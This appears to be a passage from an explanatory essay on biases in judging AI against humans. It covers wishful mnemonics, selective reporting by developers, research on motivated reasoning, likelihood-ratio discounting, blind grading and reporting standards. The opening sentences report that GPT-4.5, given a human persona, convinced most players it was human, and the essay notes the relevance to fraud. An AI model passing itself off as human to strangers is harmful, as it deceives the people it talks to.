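Still, the result is strong evidence for the narrower claim that these models could replace a stranger in a short text conversation without most people noticing, which matters for fraud and for jobs that consist of such conversations. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 69% of its games with students and 76% with Prolific workers, so the result doesn't depend on a single group. People also struggle when the writer isn't trying to deceive them. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants correctly identified therapists'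 replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2%, both close to guessing.

### Names that promise too much

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names part of a program UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, though the computer would run it the same way under any other name. McDermott suggested using a meaningless name instead and seeing whether the program still looked intelligent.

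The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has applied the idea to benchmarks. In her 2024 essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, named after a *Nature* headline, she objects that the headline takes test names such as "reading comprehension" and "visual commonsense reasoning" at face value.

One reason not to judge machines by performance alone is that they can use shortcuts. Mitchell describes a system that identified skin cancer in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, because photographs of harmless spots were less likely to include one. Described as "skin cancer detection", it looked like a rival to doctors. Objecting to its method is not mechanistic chauvinism, because the method would fail on a photograph of a tumour without a ruler.

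Names can also bias readers in favour of humans. Calling a language model "autocomplete" suggests that it can't do anything difficult, but the name is no more evidence of that than the name UNDERSTAND is evidence of understanding. Plain descriptions help to prevent both biases. If a headline said that a system "picks out the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question" better than crowd workers, readers would neither dismiss the result nor imagine that the system could review a novel.

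### Lowering our standards to suit the machine

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues in his 2010 book *You Are Not a Gadget* that when a machine seems intelligent, we may not be able to tell whether it has improved or we have lowered our standards. People adapt to machines, for example when teachers teach to standardised tests to get their pupils good ratings from an algorithm.

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 90% of simple questions correctly and 30% of hard ones. At first half of the questions are hard, and it gets 60% right. Customers learn to ask it fewer hard questions, until only one in six is hard, and its success rate rises to 80% even though the chatbot itself hasn't improved. The bank may wrongly conclude that it has, or that it now does most of what a human adviser does. Testing the chatbot on the original mix of questions would reveal the mistake, because its success rate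 would fall back to 60%.

There is some experimental evidence for a related effect. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional skills, people attribute a humanlike mind to them and then judge real people, such as employees, as less human. Machines with abilities beyond those of humans had the opposite effect. This supports Lanier's idea that our view of machines can lower our view of people, but the evidence concerns how human we consider other people, not the standard we set for intelligence.

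Other experiments suggest that comparison with machines can raise people's view of humans as well as lower it. Horton and colleagues found that people rated a painting labelled as human-made more highly after seeing one labelled as AI-made than after seeing another labelled as human-made, and Santoro and Monin's participants put more emphasis on distinctively human attributes. Lanier has described a real possibility, but it cannot explain the large share of recent progress measured on fixed tests, because a mathematics problem does not get easier when people expect less of each other.

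### Who profits from the verdict

Developers have an interest in results that favour their machines, and they choose which tests to report, which settings to use and which people to compare the machines with. Some famous comparisons overstated how well the machine did against people, including OpenAI's bar exam percentile and Microsoft's test against doctors.

Selective reporting could make a model appear to outperform professionals even if every reported number is accurate. Suppose a model and a group of professionals are equally good at 20 different tasks, and the measured gap on each has a standard error of 2 points. There is about a 5% chance that the measured scores will put the model more than 3.3 points ahead on any given task, and a 64% chance that they will do so on at least one of the 20. A company that announces only its best result will therefore probably be able to report a lead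 of that size, and readers can't correct for this unless they know about the other 19 results.

Evaluators have more mixed interests. A company that sells difficult tests, such as Mercor, benefits both when models outgrow the old tests and when they fail the new ones. Evaluators may also depend on developers for access to models, which gives them a reason not to offend those developers. On the human side, professional associations and publishers may profit from the belief that their members or authors are irreplaceable.

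A commercial interest in a result is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is wrong. Others could criticise Microsoft AI's comparison because the company disclosed the restrictions on the doctors who took part. These cases show how commercial interests can affect a verdict, but not how much they usually do.

### How strong the evidence is for each bias

| Bias | Best evidence | Main weakness |
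|---|---|---|
| Preferring work labelled as human | Randomised experiments with tens of thousands of people | Some of the preference may be reasonable |
| AI effect | Randomised experiments on what is essential to being human, and historical cases | The experiments didn't ask about intelligence, and some revisions were right |
| Anthropofabulation | Cases in which people did worse than the headline human score | They don't show how common the mistake is |
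| Auxiliary oversight | Models that succeeded after researchers changed the test | Changing the test can also make it too easy |
| Mechanistic chauvinism | A conceptual argument | Differences in method sometimes do predict failure |
| ELIZA effect | People who took ELIZA for a human in 23% of games | Some chose it because it seemed unlike an AI |
| Wishful mnemonics | Benchmarks whose names claim more than they test | The effect of the names on readers is unclear |
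| Lowered standards | Experiments on how human people seem | They didn't measure standards of intelligence |
| Commercial interest | Individual claims that flattered the machine | Honest mistakes could explain some of them |

The best-measured bias favours humans, but that doesn't mean biases in favour of humans are stronger overall. Researchers can easily label work as human-made or AI-made at random, but they can't randomly assign which companies profit from AI.

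The label effect is also limited to tasks where people judge quality. It might easily reverse a close contest between two stories, but it can't affect a multiple-choice exam that a computer marks. Biases in favour of machines are a greater risk in such exams, because a developer can choose the exam, its name and the people who sit it before anyone sees the scores.

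## How to discount wishful thinking

If a commentator wants humans to stay ahead, how much less we should believe her depends on how strongly wishes affect beliefs in general, and on what she would have said if the machine were ahead.

### How strongly wishes affect beliefs

In a 1989 experiment that Kunda reviews, people saw a man answer every sample question in a history quiz correctly. Some expected him to be their partner in the quiz and others their opponent. The future opponents, who presumably hoped he was weak, rated his ability lower than the future partners did. They also thought luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student was better at it. In effect, they raised the human baseline, which made his perfect score less impressive. They still rated him above average, which fits Kunda's view that people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it.

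Kunda tried to separate the effects of wishes and prior beliefs in a study about caffeine. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference. They had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as women, so the doubts of women who consumed a lot probably came from what they stood to lose.

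Nobody was going to check these judgements, whereas people who predict an event know it may soon prove them wrong, which could restrain them, as Krizan and Windschitl (2007) point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. Their review covers only experiments in which researchers varied which outcome people wanted, because surveys can't separate wishes from other causes. In the 1932 American presidential election, for example, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win, but what voters had heard about the candidates could have shaped both their preferences and their forecasts.

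In the most common experiment, people draw a card from a pack and win or lose points if it is marked. Before drawing, they say whether they expect a marked card. Among undergraduates in 1953, 61% expected one when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points. Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such studies:

| What people were asked for | Samples | Effect of wanting the outcome |
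|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no prediction in a game of chance | 12 | Multiplies the odds of predicting it by 2.26 |
| A probability or degree of confidence in a game of chance | 9 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| A probability in a more realistic setting | 5 | 0.20 standard deviations |

Multiplying the odds by 2.26 would raise the share of people who predict an outcome from 40% to 60%. Yet wishes made no difference when people gave a probability. *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* offers one explanation, that people often judge the chances realistically but guess what they want when they have to guess. Krizan and Windschitl also note that anyone who knows half the cards are marked can answer "50%". Wishes may therefore still affect the probabilities people give when nobody knows the odds.

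An effect of 0.20 means that the average person who wants an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 58% of people who don't. But results varied widely across the five samples. People were clearly too hopeful about their own team in a darts contest. In a trivia contest they were too hopeful about their teammate on easy subjects, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic on hard ones, such as baroque music.

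#### Judging studies by their conclusions

In *Wishful Thinking*, Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied 36 people who expected to have children and believed that home care was better for a child than day care. Half of them still planned to use day care, so they had a reason to hope this belief was wrong.

Participants read about two fictional studies. One randomly assigned children to day care or home care, and the other compared statistically matched children. The researchers varied which study supported day care and which supported home care. People who planned to use day care rated the matching study much more favourably, relative to the randomised one, when it supported day care. Those who planned to keep their children at home tended to rate it relatively more favourably when it supported home care.

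Participants also rated the two kinds of care on a scale from 1 (day care far superior) to 9 (home care far superior). After reading the mixed evidence, the average rating among people who planned to use day care fell from 7.72 to 4.89, almost exactly the midpoint. Among the others, it fell only from 7.89 to 7.17.

The shift is striking, but each group had only 18 people, and their plans were not randomly assigned. People who plan to use day care may believe in home care less firmly, even if they give it the same rating, and mixed evidence should shift a weak belief further. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the study.

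#### Later experiments and failed replications

Larger experiments have since found that people's wishes affect what they report seeing. Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, had 1,116 people identify patterns on a screen. One of two possible patterns meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They identified 78.0% of the harmless patterns correctly but only 69.7% of the threatening ones, although a wrong answer did not protect them and could cost them a bonus.

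Wishful thinking was greater when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In three of the four experiments, a higher bonus for accuracy made people try harder but didn't reduce their errors or their wishful thinking. In the fourth, people could get the right answer by counting dots. About 40% of them counted more often when the bonus was higher, and their wishful thinking decreased. Paying people to be accurate seems to help only if they can use the extra effort to get better evidence.

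In the published version of the paper, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) report that the effect disappears when a pattern signals a possible gain rather than a possible loss. If the same is true of opinions about AI, a translator's fear of losing her income may distort her judgement more than an investor's hope of profit distorts his. But an investor who already owns shares can also fear a loss.

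Other findings have held up less well. *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (Vosgerau, 2010) attributed optimism and pessimism to people misinterpreting their own arousal, but de Molière and Harris (2016) could not replicate the results. Another well-known study found that people who were good with numbers were the most biased in reading political data. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found motivated reasoning in general but not this pattern, and other attempts to replicate the study have had mixed results. So it is too early to assume that clever commentators are more or less wishful than others.

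In 2011 Massey, Simmons and Armor still described the direct effect of preferences on beliefs as controversial. *Not by desire alone* says there is now less reason to doubt the effect, because researchers have found it when they assigned people's wishes at random and when they offered as much as $50 for accuracy.

Wishes seem to have a real but usually modest effect on what people believe, which is largest when the evidence is ambiguous and nobody will check the answer. Both conditions often hold for the claim that humans are still ahead. People also differ in how wishful they are. Engelmann and colleagues found that some participants consistently erred against their wishes, so we shouldn't apply the same correction to everyone.

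### What a wishful claim is worth as evidence

A belief can be both wished for and true. Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A writer quoted on the web page *motivated cognition* gives an example from his own life. Until about 1990 he rated the evil of Communism at 7 or 8 out of 10, and he later decided that 10 was right. He had underestimated it because the people who had said 10 all along seemed hysterical, which put him off looking at their evidence.

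A wish does make someone's assertion weaker evidence, and a likelihood ratio tells us how much weaker. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take a commentator who says "humans are ahead" with probability 0.9 if they are and 0.6 if they aren't. Her likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. We then use this rule:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

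If we initially thought humans and the machine were equally likely to be ahead, the odds were 1 to 1. Her assertion changes them to 1.5 to 1 in favour of humans, a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%, which is only ten percentage points higher than before.

If she always names one side or the other, she admits that the machine is ahead with probability 0.4 when it is and 0.1 when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her admission raises an even prior to 80%. It is stronger evidence than her usual claim because she would rarely make it if it were false.

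If someone would say "humans are ahead" whatever the evidence, his saying so has a likelihood ratio of 1. If we thought the claim was 50% likely before he spoke, we should still think so afterward. A biased person's support for a claim is therefore no reason to believe the opposite.

A company's silence can be evidence that its system lost. Suppose we know that a company compared its system with doctors, and that it would publish the result 90% of the time if the system won and 20% of the time if it lost. If it publishes nothing, the likelihood ratio for a win is 0.1 / 0.8, or one eighth, and a 50% prior probability of a win falls to 11%.

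Several wishful commentators can be more convincing than one, but only if they form their opinions separately. Three independent commentators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, which raises an even prior to 77%. If two of them only repeat the third, the probability should stay at 60%, the same as for one commentator.

#### Where the numbers come from

The best source for a commentator's likelihood ratio is her record. Suppose she said "humans are ahead" in nine of the ten comparisons that humans won and in six of the ten that the machine won. Her estimated ratio would be 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. But ten comparisons is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.6 runs from 0.26 to 0.88. Even if the 0.9 were exact, her ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 3.4.

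We can discount her claim without knowing why she was wrong. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats distinguishing motivated reasoning from other causes of bias as an unsolved problem. A wish, an old habit or a bad source could each make her say "humans are ahead" in six out of ten cases where they aren't, and we should discount her claim by the same amount whichever was the cause.

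If a commentator gives a probability instead of a verdict, we can try to correct it for wishful thinking. In the model of *Priors and desires*, a person's interest in an outcome affects her belief as if it were part of the evidence. Suppose she puts the chance that humans are ahead at 80%, and we think her wish doubled the odds. Her odds are 4 to 1, so without the wish they would be 2 to 1, or 67%. If she says 98%, the same correction lowers it only to 96%. In this model, a wish changes belief most in people who would otherwise be unsure.

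### Mistakes in discounting

People are tempted to discount only their opponents. Suppose a sceptic says humans are ahead and an enthusiast says the machine is, and both are equally wishful, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Their claims cancel, so a reader who started at 50% should stay there. But a reader who agrees with the sceptic might discount the enthusiast correctly and treat the sceptic as right nine times out of ten, with a ratio of 9. The odds that humans are ahead then become 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1, and the reader is 86% sure of it instead of 50%.

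Another mistake is to discount the same wish twice. The commentator's ratio of 1.5 already allows for her wish, so a reader who works out 60% and then cuts it to 55% "because she would say that" has discounted it again. The same mistake can happen with a baseline. If a sceptic guesses that professionals would score 90%, and a test then shows that they score 75%, we should use 75%. We shouldn't lower it further to allow for sceptics' tendency to exaggerate, because the test result doesn't depend on the sceptic's guess.

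People also discount measurements as if they were opinions. Suppose the same sceptic tests professionals and finds them 5 points ahead of the machine, with a standard error of 2 points for the gap. If the errors follow a bell curve, a true gap of 5 points makes this result about 23 times as likely as no gap would. A reader who had thought the two equally likely should now be 96% sure that the professionals are ahead, but would stop at 60% if they treated the result as one more claim by a known sceptic.

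Wishful thinking can still affect which measurements get published, since someone who runs many tests can report only the best result. We should therefore ask how many tests were run and who chose the conditions. If the answers are satisfactory, we should accept the result, whoever produced it.

### Safeguards and what they prevent

Resolving to be fair isn't enough to prevent wishful thinking, and better evidence is a more reliable remedy. Kunda suggests that wanting to be accurate may even strengthen the effect of a wish, because a careful person builds a better justification for the conclusion she hopes for, though nobody had seriously tested this when Kunda wrote. Engelmann and colleagues found that participants were less wishful when the patterns were clearer. Similarly, testing 200 professionals leaves less room for wishful thinking than guessing how they would do.

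Researchers should fix the baseline and the criterion before they see any results. Otherwise, with three reference groups, two harnesses and a choice between the first attempt and the best of five, they could make 12 comparisons from the same data and report the one they like. Readers can similarly judge a study's method before they look at its conclusion. Participants in Bastardi and colleagues' study couldn't do this because they learned the results before they rated the methods. Researchers can still be wishful when they choose the plan, even if they fix it in advance. If they find a flaw later, they should still be free to correct it, as long as they report the results with and without the correction.

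Blind grading prevents graders from marking work down because a machine produced it, or up because they want the machine to succeed. It fails if the style reveals which answers came from the machine. Researchers can check by asking the graders to guess whether a person or a machine produced each answer. If they are right about half the time, the blinding worked, but if they are right 90% of the time, it mostly failed.

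The easiest safeguard is to swap the words "human" and "machine" in one's own argument. Suppose a sceptic writes that a machine passed an exam only because it had practised on similar questions. After the swap, this becomes "the lawyer passed only because she had practised on similar questions", which nobody would hold against her. The sceptic may still be right to discount the result, because the machine may have memorised the actual questions, but then he should say so and look for evidence of it. An enthusiast who excuses a model's failure because the instructions were unclear should ask whether she would excuse a person's failure for the same reason.

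A sceptic and an enthusiast can also run a study together, agreeing beforehand on the participants, the tools, the number of attempts and the gap that would count as a win. Each has a reason to object to conditions that favour the other side, and neither can easily dismiss the result afterwards. But they won't catch an error they share, such as a faulty answer key they both trust.

Independent testers reduce the influence of commercial interests, provided that they can publish unwelcome results and have the access they need. But they may have wishes of their own, and may find it offensive that a machine could outdo people. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* (Colombo, Bucher and Inbar, 2015) found that the moral offensiveness of a hypothesis biased people's judgements of it as an explanation, even after accounting for how likely they already thought it was.

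#### What a report should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, requires developers to disclose many of these choices. A report must describe the human participants' expertise and resources, how the developers recruited them and elicited their performance, how well they did, and how their test differed from the machine's. A developer with no human baseline must explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible and offer another comparison.

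The report should also state which results would show that the model has the dangerous capability and which would rule it out, what would falsify the developer's conclusions, and whether the developer registered these conditions in advance. It should describe notable disagreements about what the results mean and predict how models will perform in the near future, so that a sceptic inside the company can record an objection before anyone knows who was right.

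If OpenAI's bar exam announcement had followed these rules, readers would have known immediately that its comparison group came from a February sitting. But the standard covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still use a poor baseline. It is also written for chemistry and biology benchmarks, although it describes itself as relatively straightforward to extend to other fields.

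### What scored forecasts can show

Forecasts are a useful check because we can eventually compare them with what happened. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. If machines reach a certain score on seven of ten benchmarks, a forecaster who gave each a 30% chance gets a Brier score of (7 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.37, and one who gave each 70% gets 0.21. Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time would get 0.25, which is better than the forecaster who said 30%.

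The Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts had underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. They may not have wanted machines to improve, but there are at least two other explanations. They may have been cautious, perhaps because predicting too much progress is more embarrassing than predicting too little. Or they may have made a mistake, such as extending an old trend after progress had sped up.

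These explanations make different predictions. If wishes were responsible, the experts who would most dislike rapid progress should have underestimated it most. If the forecasters were just cautious, they should also underestimate rapid change in fields they have no feelings about, such as battery prices. If the experts had misjudged the trend, they should do much better once they have seen the new data. The institute could test the first prediction by asking its panel members which outcome they hope for.

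Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so ten low forecasts aren't independent mistakes. A single unexpected improvement in how companies train their models could have caused all of them, which makes it harder to tell a lasting bias from one surprise.

The record is a reason to expect somewhat faster progress on benchmarks than these experts forecast. It is weaker evidence about their forecasts for whole occupations, because a job involves much that benchmarks don't measure. If the experts have already raised their forecasts in response to their mistakes, raising them again for the same reason would correct for those mistakes twice.

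### Two claims

Suppose a columnist who hopes humans will stay ahead writes that people are still far better than machines at the ARC-AGI-3 games, citing scores of 100% for people and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize published both numbers, so his hope can't have changed them and we shouldn't discount them.

The columnist's hope may have affected which numbers he chose. The 100% is a panel score, which only means that at least two people finished each game. He would be unlikely to agree that machines scored 100% if at least two of ten AI models finished each game. The average tester may have scored above or below 62.7%. The columnist also left out Astra's 99.9% score with the other harness.

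His numbers therefore don't support his claim about people in general. With the second harness, the results are strong evidence against it, at least for the typical player. His opinion adds no evidence, because it rests on the same results. We shouldn't count his hope as a further reason to think that machines are ahead.

Microsoft claims that its system correctly diagnosed difficult cases more than four times as often as experienced physicians. Microsoft would like this to be true, but the measured gap of about 60 percentage points is far too large to result from chance or from publishing the best of a few tests. Since the result is a measurement and not an opinion, a doctor has no good reason to dismiss it just because Microsoft sells AI.

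Microsoft's interest matters more for the test conditions, because it decided that the doctors would work without textbooks or colleagues. We can swap the labels here too. If doctors had consulted each other and beaten a system working without its simulated panel of physicians, Microsoft would probably have called the comparison unfair.

The test didn't directly show whether the system would beat generalists who work as they normally do. Someone might judge that a gap this large had a 50% chance of appearing if the system is better under normal conditions and a 10% chance if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of 5 raises an even prior to 83%. Someone who thinks textbooks and colleagues make an enormous difference might replace the 10% with 25%, which gives a ratio of 2 and a probability of 67%. Both readers should think the system is probably better, and they can reach that conclusion without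 estimating how much Microsoft wanted it to win.
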